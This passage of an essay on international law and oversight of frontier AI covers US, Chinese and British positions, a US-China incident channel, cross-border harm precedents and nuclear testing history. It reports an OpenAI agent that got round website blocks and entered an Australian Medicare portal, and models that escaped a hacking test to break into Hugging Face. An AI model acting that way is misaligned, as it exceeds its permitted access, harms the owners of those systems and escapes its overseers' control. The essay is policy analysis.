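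How easily anyone could capture the body depends on its voting rules, which its founders would choose. The International Monetary Fund gives more votes to members that contribute more money, so the United States can block the largest decisions by itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI agency could do the same for host states. But an agency whose hosts can block its decisions protects everyone else less, and inspections might never happen if Washington and Beijing both had to approve each one.

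The fear of capture is therefore a good reason to reject a veto that a simple majority of states could use, but not to reject notification, because an office that forwards incident reports makes few decisions that anyone could capture. The objection about delay is even weaker against such an office, since it can forward a warning before any committee has agreed on a standard.

The remaining objection is that a limited agreement could drift into foreign oversight. Institutions do grow. The atomic agency, for example, adopted much more intrusive inspection rules in 1997, forty years after it was founded, but those rules bind only the states that have signed an additional protocol. The United States could agree to share incident reports in a text that expressly creates no right of inspection, and any further step would need its signature again. Political pressure to take that step would grow,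 and this may be what Kratsios really dislikes, but governments ordinarily have to live with pressure to accept a better argument.

Britain prefers a smaller forum. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the developers were right to say that the world can't leave it to them to prevent disaster. He promised to put control of AI at the heart of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, aiming for a single set of global standards. The G20 includes the United States, China and most of the other large economies, so working through it would avoid a vote of 193 states and might be faster. It would also leave out most of the countries exposed to the risk. Norway, which helped to launch the September call, isn't a member, though it has since agreed, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to cooperate with Britain on AI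 security and international governance. Kenya is represented only through the African Union. Global standards also wouldn't give anyone the power to inspect laboratories for compliance.

### Access instead of control

Kratsios's invitation to allies is the most interesting part of the American answer because it offers exposed states wider access to American AI. Hansson holds that a risk is acceptable only when the people exposed to it get a fair share of the benefits. If he is right, wider access could make the risk more acceptable without any oversight.

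In the earlier example, a project brought each outsider benefits worth 10 and a 5 percent chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss was 50, which left the outsider 40 behind. If access to the best models raises an ally's benefits to 70 and the expected loss stays the same, the ally is 20 ahead and has much less to complain about.

The ally could have both access and control, so it doesn't follow that it should prefer access. Suppose oversight reduces the benefits by a tenth and halves the chance of catastrophe. The ally then gets 63 and expects to lose 25, which leaves it 38 ahead instead of 20. On these figures, oversight is worth having for the ally whenever it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points, because a reduction of that size offsets the lost benefits. The American argument works only if oversight would lower the chance by less than that, or would reduce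 the benefits by much more. Kratsios may believe this, but the offer of access doesn't show it.

The offer is also only for allies and partners. Other countries stay 40 behind and have no more reason to accept the risk than before. Even an ally has to trust that the access will last, and the cut-off of Mythos in June showed that it may not. If an ally gave up a claim to oversight in return for access, the host could still take that access away.

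Access to strong models reduces some of the danger. A government that has one can find security flaws in its hospitals' software before an attacker does. Delangue told the Council that the biggest risk is the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. Wider access would narrow both gaps, but it would do little about a system that escapes from a laboratory before anyone outside has heard of it.

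Many governments would probably accept the American offer anyway. Stanford's workshop found that they worried more about dependence on foreign companies than about shared catastrophe, and the September call says that stronger oversight must not widen the gap in access to the benefits. But accepting the offer would not show that these governments had no claim to oversight, since they can only bargain away a claim they already have.

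### China's support for the United Nations

China took the opposite side in New York, at least in words, and called for shared global governance of AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. ABC News reports that Fu also attacked countries that form a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and make others choose between camps. He named nobody, but the description fits the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in June.

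Fu's complaint about blocs resembles Ryan's, and it has some merit from the standpoint of an exposed state. But he combined it with the principle that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. That is also a claim of sovereignty, and a government could easily invoke it against an inspector who wanted a dangerous model withdrawn.

The limited evidence mostly suggests that Beijing would not let a UN inspector into a Chinese laboratory. China didn't sign the September call, which was a very mild request for UN oversight. The open-source models that Fu recommended let foreigners examine a finished model, which is more than OpenAI or Anthropic allows with its best ones, and Beijing can't cut off a model that people have already downloaded. But nobody can recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous, and downloading it reveals nothing about the systems that a laboratory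 hasn't released. China's offer resembles the American one in that both countries would rather give others AI than let them check how it is made.

Chinese regulators issued the third version of a national AI safety framework on 14 September, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026). The framework is domestic and gives outsiders no way to check whether companies follow it. According to the same article, two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were expected to brief the Council. Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes only the briefings by Bengio and the three Western executives, so there is no Chinese counterpart to Amodei's proposal that states verify each other's commitments.

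China has, however, accepted international inspectors at its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as the United States has. Its rivals accepted them too as part of the bargain, and no such bargain is on offer for AI. While the United States refuses all global governance of AI, China can support it without being asked to admit inspectors. An American proposal for mutual inspection would test China's sincerity much better than an American refusal does. Exposed states could also make a smaller request, that China report incidents at its own laboratories to the UN's scientific panel without waiting for the United States.

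### The American and Chinese incident channel

Two days after Kratsios spoke, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They agreed to this even though Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed that it must develop under human control, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports.

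*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' terms, which are very short. Each government promises a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round in or by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The Chinese text uses the term "AI", while the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Both presumably mean the same thing, but someone who took the American wording literally could conclude that the channel covers only systems far beyond human ability, and not the kind of incident that has already happened.

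Neither passage defines an incident, although Bengio had asked for a common definition that same week. Neither requires a government to give a warning or sets a deadline for one. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, calls the one-page Chinese statement on the summit light on details. Before the summit, economic officials from both countries had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. If the channel ends up being used this way, it will be notification in the full sense, but so far there is no rule about when to use it.

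The channel connects only Washington and Beijing. Its published terms do not entitle any other state to receive a warning or a copy of one, or to take part in the dialogue. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. If the channel had existed when the agent got in, the United States could have used it to tell China, but the agreement would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

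There is a reasonable explanation for limiting the line to two governments. If an American agent breaks into a Chinese power company, Beijing may take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate, and a quick call could prevent that. The summit produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, which suggests that both governments were thinking about escalation. Every other country benefits if they avoid a war. Two governments can also keep a report confidential more easily than 193 can, which matters because an attacker might learn from a detailed report how to repeat the incident.

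But a warning needn't contain the details. "An agent has escaped and is attacking hospital software of this type" would help a ministry in Oslo or Nairobi while revealing very little about the model to a thief. The United States has now accepted that it may have a duty to tell a foreign government about failures in an American laboratory, and it has accepted this for China, its main rival, before offering the same generally to its allies. China is different because it can endanger the United States in return. Norway and Kenya are just as exposed to an escaped American system, but they have no comparable danger of their own to report.

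## Cross-border harm in law: from the Trail smelter to an AI agent in an Australian database

In law, the sovereignty objection starts from the rule, which hardly anyone disputes, that a state has exclusive authority over its own territory. Other states may not send officials there or give orders to its companies without its consent. But every state has this authority, and fumes or mines in one state can interfere with it in another. In such cases since the 1930s, international courts and tribunals have developed a duty to prevent harm, under which a state must take due care that activities under its control do not seriously damage other states. It is less clear how much this duty lets an endangered state do for itself, and the two oldest cases seem at first to conflict.

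### The smelter at Trail

In the 1920s, one of the largest smelters in North America was in Trail, British Columbia, about eleven kilometres north of the American border. Wind carried its sulphur dioxide down the Columbia valley into Washington state, where it damaged crops and trees. The American government took up the farmers' complaints. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage done before 1932, and both governments agreed to let three arbitrators decide the rest.

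In 1938 the arbitrators awarded another $78,000 and put the smelter under a trial regime, which two scientists supervised. In their final decision of 1941 they held that no state may use its territory, or let anyone else use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applied only if the case was serious and there was clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

The permanent regime required the company to run instruments that recorded wind, air turbulence and sulphur dioxide. The company also had to keep its hourly emissions below limits that varied with the weather and the growing season, and to send both governments a monthly summary of where its sulphur went. If one government later wanted to change the rules and the other refused, a commission of scientists could decide. The United States thus obtained binding limits on a private company abroad and regular data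 about its operations, which is more than the September call requested for AI.

But it obtained them with Canada's consent. The convention asked the arbitrators what "measures or régime" the smelter should adopt, so both governments had authorized them to impose one. Canada also had something to gain from the principle, since Ontario lies downwind of Detroit's factories. The case is a good precedent for what a common regulator may do once the host has accepted it, but a poor one for forcing a regulator on a host that refuses. The tribunal also required clear and convincing evidence of harm. The farmers could point to scorched leaves year after year, but nobody can produce such evidence of an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

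### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Corfu and Albania, and more than forty sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania liable because Albania must have known about them and warned nobody, even though its lookouts had reported the ships nearly two hours before the first explosion. The Court later set the compensation at about £844,000.

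Britain had no direct proof of what Albania knew. The Court refused to presume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory. But it let the victim rely more freely on inference, because a state that controls a place can keep others from collecting evidence there. Albania had watched the strait closely, and naval experts the Court sent to the coast concluded that lookouts would have noticed the minelaying. The same approach would help a country harmed by a foreign AI laboratory, since most of the direct evidence would be in the laboratory's records.

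Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy returned without Albania's consent and swept twenty-two mines from the strait. Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before somebody removed it. This was a better excuse than most, since sailors had died, Albania's diplomatic replies had been slow, and the sweep made the strait safer for other ships. The judges nevertheless held unanimously that the operation violated Albanian sovereignty. They thought a right to enter another country in search of evidence would in practice belong to the most powerful states.

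This is the closest precedent for the critics' view that exposure gives a state no right of inspection. Britain had already been harmed and still could not lawfully investigate on its own. A Norwegian government that only fears an accident has a weaker case for sending uninvited inspectors into a laboratory in California. The judges' reason also applies to AI, because most exposed states are weak. A right of forcible inspection would be far more useful to the United States against a Chinese laboratory than to Kenya against a laboratory in any country.

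But the decision gives little support to a host that wants to refuse all access and withhold all information. The Court declared Britain's sweep unlawful but imposed no further penalty, and it used the mines Britain had recovered as evidence. The Court's own experts also visited the Albanian coast lawfully, with Albania's consent. And a host that knows of a danger must warn its neighbours, or pay for the harm if it doesn't.

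### Duties that apply before any harm

Albania paid compensation after sailors it had failed to warn were killed. Compensation after the fact is of little use against a catastrophe, so exposed states need the law to impose duties before harm occurs. The Court has found some such duties in environmental law, mostly in disputes about rivers.

In 2003 and 2005 Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on its bank of the River Uruguay, which it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required it to inform a joint river commission first, but it did not. In *Pulp Mills* (2010) the Court found that Uruguay had broken this duty, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution by the one mill that was running. The Court refused Argentina's request to have that mill dismantled and treated its finding of a breach as sufficient redress.

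Two other parts of the judgment are more useful for AI. The Court held that general international law, and not just the river treaty, now requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. But it let each state decide what the assessment must contain, which is a large concession to the host. The Court also rejected Argentina's argument that Uruguay could not build until the two countries agreed or a court ruled. It held that Uruguay had to wait while it notified and negotiated, but could build at its own risk once negotiations had failed, so a neighbour can delay a project but cannot veto it.

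In *Costa Rica v Nicaragua* (2015), the International Court of Justice set out the order of these duties. Before starting a risky activity, a state must check whether it could do significant harm in another country and, if so, carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other country and consult it in good faith where that is necessary to work out how to prevent or reduce the harm. Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan River, which runs along the border, but the Court found too little risk to require an assessment.

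Costa Rica had built a road of about 160 kilometres, much of it beside the same river, without assessing its environmental impact. It pleaded an emergency, because Nicaragua had sent people into a disputed area nearby. The Court was not persuaded that any emergency justified skipping the assessment, and held Costa Rica in breach even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm from the road. An American official who said the race with China leaves no time for assessment would be making a similar plea. It might succeed in a real emergency, since the Court left open whether one could ever excuse a state, but a rivalry that has lasted for years is hard to describe as an emergency.

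This sequence is weak because the host takes the first step alone. If American officials decide that a training run poses no significant risk abroad, they have no duty to carry out an assessment, and foreigners may never hear of the run. A court can correct them later only if someone is still able to sue after the harm.

### The 2001 articles on prevention

The International Law Commission, a group of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly to write down and develop international law, tried to codify the duty of prevention in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Some of the articles restate existing law and others propose improvements. They never became a treaty, so they bind states only where they match customary international law.

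The articles' definition of risk suits AI well because it includes a low probability of disastrous harm. A state must require prior authorisation for any hazardous activity and assess the risk before granting it. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, the state must notify the countries likely to suffer it, send them the available technical information, and give them up to six months to respond before it decides. It must then consult them and seek a solution that balances everyone's interests fairly. If they can't agree, the state may still authorise the activity, but it must take the other countries' interests into account.

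A country that has not been notified can start the process itself by explaining, with documents, why it thinks it is in danger. This is useful for frontier AI, since outsiders often learn about a model from a leak or a company announcement. During the talks, the country can also ask the host to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable time. If the dispute continues, either side can ask for an impartial fact-finding commission. Its report would not bind anyone, though both sides would have to consider it in good faith.

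Article 14 lets a host withhold information that is vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets, but the host must cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can. A laboratory could therefore keep its model weights and training methods secret while its government shared the results of safety tests. However, the host decides what is vital, and the exposed state cannot easily tell whether that decision is honest. In the Corfu case, Britain declined to show the Court certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it.

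In an emergency, Article 17 requires the host to notify the countries in danger without delay and by the fastest means it has. The Commission's commentary describes Article 14 as a narrow exception to the duties to share information about planned and continuing activities, and does not extend it to emergencies. So a government might leave sensitive details out of a warning, but secrecy would not justify sending no warning.

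The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, which is an important limit for software. The Commission had things like chemical plants and dams in mind. The articles probably cover an escaped agent that shuts down a power station, since people freeze or hospitals lose power, but probably not one that copies some statistics from a server. A state that uses superintelligence to dominate others through trade or diplomacy is even further from what the Commission meant to cover, because the Commission deliberately left out harm from economic policy.

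### The climate opinion of July 2025

The obvious objection to most of these precedents is that a private company runs the laboratory and its government may know little about it. The Court addressed a similar problem on 23 July 2025, when it advised the General Assembly on states' climate change obligations. Private companies and households produce most greenhouse gases. The Court held unanimously that a state can be in breach if it fails to take the regulatory measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. A state that ignored the problem has no defence if a careful government would have regulated it.

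The Court considers the standard of care stringent where the threatened harm is serious. It depends on established science, accepted standards and the state's capabilities. The Court also held that states owe the duty to protect the climate to the international community as a whole, so a country can invoke a breach without having suffered special damage. If the same were true of catastrophic AI risk, Kenya could complain about an American laboratory before Kenyans in particular had been harmed.

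That condition is very uncertain. The Court's climate opinion is not binding, and it concerns a danger that scientists have measured for decades and that nearly every government has joined treaties to address. For AI, there is only a preliminary report from a UN panel, and no agreed standard for a safe training run. Without such a standard, a host government accused of carelessness can answer that nobody has established what care requires. Uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction when the harm might be irreversible, as the Court accepted for the climate, but it does make a particular government's failure to do enough much harder to prove.

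### How much oversight the law supports

The duty to warn other states of danger has the firmest legal support. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice ordered a state to pay compensation for failing to warn of mines. Because that case didn't involve pollution, the duty to warn doesn't depend on treating AI as an environmental matter.

Claims to be informed and consulted also have legal support, mainly from environmental law. An American lawyer would object that a rule about mills and roads doesn't automatically apply to computer programs, and that states have never accepted such a rule for software. The objection has some force because Britain, Israel and New Zealand have all doubted that a binding duty of due diligence already exists for cyber operations, though UN members have endorsed a voluntary norm against knowingly letting anyone use their territory for wrongful acts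 online. But the Court derived the duty of assessment from the duty of care. Nobody can take care to prevent a harm without finding out how likely it is, whether it would come from a pulp mill or a training run.

Inspection requires the host state's consent. Canada gave it, but Albania did not consent to the Royal Navy's inspection. No decision gives an exposed state a veto. Argentina could not stop Uruguay from building, even though the two countries had a treaty about the river in question.

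### Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 test these rules. The Australian one happened first but became public second. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that on 18 June an OpenAI research team had used an internal model to look into public spending on medicines. When websites repeatedly blocked its requests, the agent looked for other ways to get the information. It entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and obtained files that were not public. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already tried and failed to get data from another Australian health agency.

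The harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor", because the portal held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical records. However, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three government systems besides the portal were potentially compromised.

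Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, which it had already reported to the police without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, having left the environment where it was testing their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

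By that time, a month had passed since the agent's intrusion into the Australian portal, and nobody in Australia knew about it. Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after the company learned of it.

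The message arrived at 2.42 in the morning in an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff found it the next afternoon in a daily check. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told Australia's cyber security centre the same day, but the prime minister's office heard only after nine days. Officials were not sure what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Albanese spoke to Sam Altman in New York and made the intrusion public on 23 September.

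Albanese was right to complain about both the delay and the manner of the warning, but nine days of the delay occurred inside the Australian government. A faster warning from abroad would have been of limited use without someone there to read it. If the agent had been attacking hospitals, even a warning sent within an hour might have sat unread for a day and a half.

### Australia's response

Albanese immediately announced a taskforce and said the government would seek advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. In its *Terms of Reference*, the prime minister's department (PM&C) told the reviewers to consider what AI companies should have to report and whether existing offences and penalties would deter such incidents. It also linked the review to Australia's work on common global standards for reporting. On 29 September, OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force of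 its own (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). The government ordered its departments to review their outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026).

A parliamentary committee wanted to go further. In a letter of 12 October, described in Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents. It also recommended that companies give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training models in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

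The government published its taskforce's eighteen recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but kept the findings secret. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists the main ones. The taskforce recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed times, explore legal protection for developers who report incidents and near misses, and consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. Albanese added that he would set up a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. His government is considering several obligations for AI companies, including rapid notification of incidents and independent evaluation of their models. The legislation is due in 2027, and much of it is still under consideration.

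Nearly all of this is Australian law that applies to companies, and Albanese complained to Altman. Australia could also have complained to the US government, and the rules on cross-border harm suggest how that argument would have gone.

### A claim against the United States

Australia could not simply treat the intrusion as an American act. Under the general law of state responsibility, a government is responsible for a private company's conduct if the company was exercising governmental authority, if it acted on the government's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the government later adopted the conduct as its own. An OpenAI team researching medicine prices meets none of these conditions. Calling the agent "rogue" would not help either side. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), Stokel-Walker reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said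 the agent in that attack did what it was asked to do and cheated. If that is also true of the Australian intrusion, it is a reason to hold OpenAI responsible for the task it set, but it doesn't connect the task to the American government.

Australia would have to argue instead that the United States failed to take due care. The United States has a strong defence for the June incident. A state breaches the rule in *Corfu Channel* by knowingly allowing the harm, and even OpenAI apparently had not noticed it. The attack on Hugging Face, which might have alerted the government, became public a month later. A victim's own carelessness can also reduce what it recovers, and Marles himself said that the statistics had not been behind "a particularly high fence". The statistics were not very sensitive either, so the loss was hardly the serious injury that the arbitrators required in the Trail case.

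Australia would answer that the American government didn't know because it had no rule requiring OpenAI to report the intrusion. OpenAI knew by 12 August at the latest that one of its agents had entered a foreign government's system. California's Senate Bill 53, as the legislature passed it in 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in at a foreign ministry that hurt nobody could fall outside that definition. If the Court's reasoning about private emissions applies to AI, a host country can't escape its duty by choosing not to be informed.

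Australia would probably lose a claim over the June incident but would have a much stronger one if a similar incident happened again. The United States has known since 21 July that a leading developer's agents can leave a test and attack strangers, and since September that they can enter an allied government's systems. If it now leaves reporting to the companies' discretion and an agent does serious damage abroad, it will struggle to argue that the damage was unforeseeable.

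Australia would also struggle to find a court. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so Australia could not sue it without its consent in the way it sued France over nuclear tests. Australia could still make several requests through diplomatic channels that would be reasonable under existing law. It could ask what American agencies knew about the intrusion and when, and what they have done to prevent another. It could ask to be consulted about how American companies contain agents they test on the open internet. Above all, it could ask for prompt government-to-government warnings, like those the United States has agreed to exchange with China, because an email to a public inbox at night does not meet the Commission's standard of "the most expeditious means."

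Australia could not demand to send its own officials into OpenAI's offices. In the Corfu Channel case, even the loss of more than forty sailors did not entitle Britain to sweep Albanian waters for mines.

### Whose sovereignty

The intrusion nevertheless gives other countries a sovereignty argument of their own. Critics of the exposure claim invoke sovereignty to keep foreign inspectors, such as Norway's, out of a laboratory in San Francisco. By the same principle, it was for Australia to decide who could enter the government computers on which the agent acted, and the laboratory's agents ought to be kept out of a Norwegian ministry.

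The small amount of damage the agent did matters less here. The Royal Navy's sweep damaged nothing of value in Albania, but it was still unlawful because the navy entered without permission. The analogy isn't exact, because the Royal Navy is an arm of the British state and OpenAI is a private company, and international law forbids states, not companies, to violate another state's sovereignty. But it does show that the host can't invoke its own territorial authority as if the whole activity took place at home.

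Australia can also act under its authority over its own territory, without any finding against the United States. A country may generally apply its criminal law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. American prosecutors have charged Chinese and Russian officers with hacking American computers from overseas, so the United States would have weak grounds to object if Australia made it a crime for a foreign developer to let an agent operate unchecked on Australian servers. Australia can also set conditions for selling AI in its market, including independent evaluation.

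The committee's proposal to put experts inside the companies is the most ambitious use of this authority. If a developer agreed to admit independent evaluators in return for doing business in Australia, the evaluators might see almost as much as inspectors would. But Australian officials would need the American government's permission to exercise official powers in San Francisco, even if the company invited them.

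This route works best for a country that has something developers want. A developer might accept evaluators to keep its Australian customers and data centres. Kenya has the same legal authority over its own market but much less to withhold, and a company with no customers in either country could ignore both. The argument from intrusion also applies only once an agent has crossed the border, or at least once a law penalises the company for such a crossing. While a dangerous model is still inside the laboratory, an exposed state can rely only on the duties of care, warning and consultation.

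## What states exposed to nuclear tests and arsenals obtained

Critics who think these duties amount to little can point to the nuclear precedent, since the threat from American and Russian arsenals gave countries like Ireland and Peru no right to oversee them. Still, Ireland sponsored the 1961 UN resolution that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Peru broke off diplomatic relations with France in 1973 over nuclear tests in the Pacific. Countries like these obtained a good deal from states that tested bombs, but much less from states that only possessed them.

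### Castle Bravo and the test ban of 1963

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield of fifteen megatons was about two and a half times what the designers had predicted. Fallout drifted onto inhabited atolls to the east, including Rongelap, where the navy took two days to evacuate everyone. It also fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. All 23 crew members got radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September.

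The Marshallese had no state of their own, because the United States administered the islands as a trustee for the UN. In April 1954 they petitioned the UN to stop the tests or, if the tests were absolutely necessary, to ensure that the Americans protected the people nearby. The UN's Trusteeship Council only urged precautions, and the United States went on testing there until 1958. Japan did somewhat better. In January 1955 the United States paid it $2 million, expressly without admitting liability. The Marshallese waited until 1986, when an agreement on their independence set up a fund of $150 million and barred further claims. A tribunal created under that agreement later awarded more than $2 billion, far more than the fund could pay.

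The protests achieved more than the petition did. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within weeks, and more than thirty million people in Japan signed an appeal against nuclear weapons. Scientists then found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and children's teeth thousands of kilometres from any test site. By the end of the decade, American and British voters knew the fallout was reaching their children, and this knowledge probably influenced their governments more than appeals from abroad did.

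In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It sharply reduced the fallout that most of the protesters had been complaining about. But it allowed underground tests, partly because the two superpowers could not agree on how many inspections were needed to verify a complete ban. Both superpowers tested more bombs after 1963 than before.

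### Australia and New Zealand against France

France refused to sign the treaty and began testing in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in 1966, according to a timetable of its tests in The Independent. Australia and New Zealand sued it in May 1973. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), an interim order, sets out Australia's argument, which is as close as any government has come to making the exposure claim in court. Australia argued that fallout landing without its consent violated its sovereignty and impaired its right to decide "whether Australia and its people shall be exposed to radiation from artificial sources". It also complained that France would not tell it the dates of the coming tests or the expected size of the explosions.

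France did not appear before the Court, but wrote that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction because France had excluded disputes about national defence when it accepted the Court's authority. It had already told Australia in a diplomatic note that Australia's own radiation committee considered the fallout harmless, and that it was hard to see which precise rule the tests broke. A state hosting an AI training run could argue much the same today, since no agreed safety standard exists for training runs.

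On 22 June 1973 the Court voted eight to six that, until it reached a final decision, France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia. The judges required only that the evidence leave open the possibility of irreparable damage, and they did not find that the fallout had hurt anyone. This standard, for a temporary order, is much lower than the clear and convincing evidence that the Trail arbitrators required. But the order covered only fallout on Australian territory, and gave no interim protection to the wider right that Australia claimed for all countries, to be free from anyone's atmospheric tests.

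One of the dissenters, Judge Ignacio-Pinto, asked whether Australia could deprive France of the right to carry out tests on French territory merely by expressing its will. This is the usual sovereignty objection, and it is a good reply to a country that only dislikes what its neighbour does at home. It is weaker when fallout from the tests contaminates the complaining country's milk.

NZHistory's *World Court condemns French nuclear tests* notes that France ignored the order and carried out more tests in the summers of 1973 and 1974. New Zealand sent a frigate to the test zone with a cabinet minister aboard, and trade unions boycotted French goods. On 8 June 1974 the French president's office announced that the programme had reached the stage where France could move its tests underground after that summer's series.

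In December 1974 the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to six, that Australia's and New Zealand's claims no longer had any object, according to its summary of the two judgments, *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*. French leaders had told the world that the atmospheric tests would stop, and the Court ruled that such a public promise binds a state that intends to be bound, even if nobody has offered anything in return. The Court therefore ended the case without deciding whether the tests had been lawful, or even whether it had jurisdiction. Australia had also asked for a ruling that the tests were unlawful, but the Court treated ending them as Australia's real aim.

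### Why France stopped

France gave a technical explanation for moving its tests underground, and the explanation has some merit. France had completed several years of atmospheric tests, including tests of hydrogen bombs, and may have needed them less. In May 1974 the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* reported that Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who had just won the presidential election, would definitely authorise more tests (*Pacific tests to go on*, 1974). He did, but after that summer they took place underground.

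The technical explanation is incomplete, though. *Reconnaître les victimes de l'exposition aux essais nucléaires français*, a French Senate report by Buffet (2026), counts thirteen underground tests in the Sahara between 1961 and 1966. France therefore knew how to test underground before it exploded its first bomb over Polynesia, although testing larger bombs beneath a coral atoll was harder. *French nuclear tests in the Pacific* (2021), by the investigative newsroom Disclose, gives another reason: the military regarded underground tests as cleaner and, above all, less visible. Valuing low visibility suggests that the government cared about foreign protest.

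Most likely, protest and the lawsuit made atmospheric testing hard to continue, and underground testing let France keep its weapons programme without those difficulties. The Court turned this change of policy into a legal obligation. This could be useful for AI. If the American government publicly undertook to warn every country about escaped systems, and clearly meant to be bound, a later administration could not lawfully drop the promise whenever it liked. A similar promise from OpenAI would not have this effect, because the rule applies only to states.

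### The attempt to reopen the case in 1995

In May 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely, France promised "utmost restraint" in testing, according to The Lawyer's *Nuclear Testing. Timetable of Events*. A month later, President Jacques Chirac announced eight more underground tests in the Pacific. New Zealand returned to the International Court of Justice, which had said in 1974 that New Zealand could come back if the basis of the judgment were affected. It asked the Court to stop the tests, or at least to forbid them until France had assessed their environmental impact. Australia, Samoa, Solomon Islands, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia asked to join the case.

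The Court refused by twelve votes to three. The United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995) explains that the judges held that the 1974 case had concerned only atmospheric tests, so only new atmospheric tests could reopen it. Judge Weeramantry dissented, arguing that New Zealand had complained about radioactive contamination in 1973 and was now making the same complaint. Andrew Kelly reported for Reuters that New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, said the decision rested on "purely technical grounds". Bolger was right, but New Zealand still had no ruling on whether France owed it an assessment. In 2010, in the pulp mills dispute, the Court first held that general international law requires such an assessment for industrial projects.

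EBSCO's *France Resumes Nuclear Testing* describes how France stopped after six of its eight planned tests, amid protests around the world, and then signed the comprehensive test ban of 1996. New Zealand took France to court twice and never obtained a ruling against it, but France has not tested a nuclear bomb since those six tests.

### The people who lived nearest

French Polynesians were more exposed than Australians, and they were French citizens. When France exploded the Centaure bomb in July 1974, the military learned 48 hours before the cloud reached Tahiti that it was heading there, but nobody told the population to take shelter. Buffet also reports that the authorities had kept stocks of iodine since 1966 but did not distribute them to civilians because they feared arousing distrust. Disclose estimates that the fallout exposed 110,000 people to dangerous levels of radioactivity.

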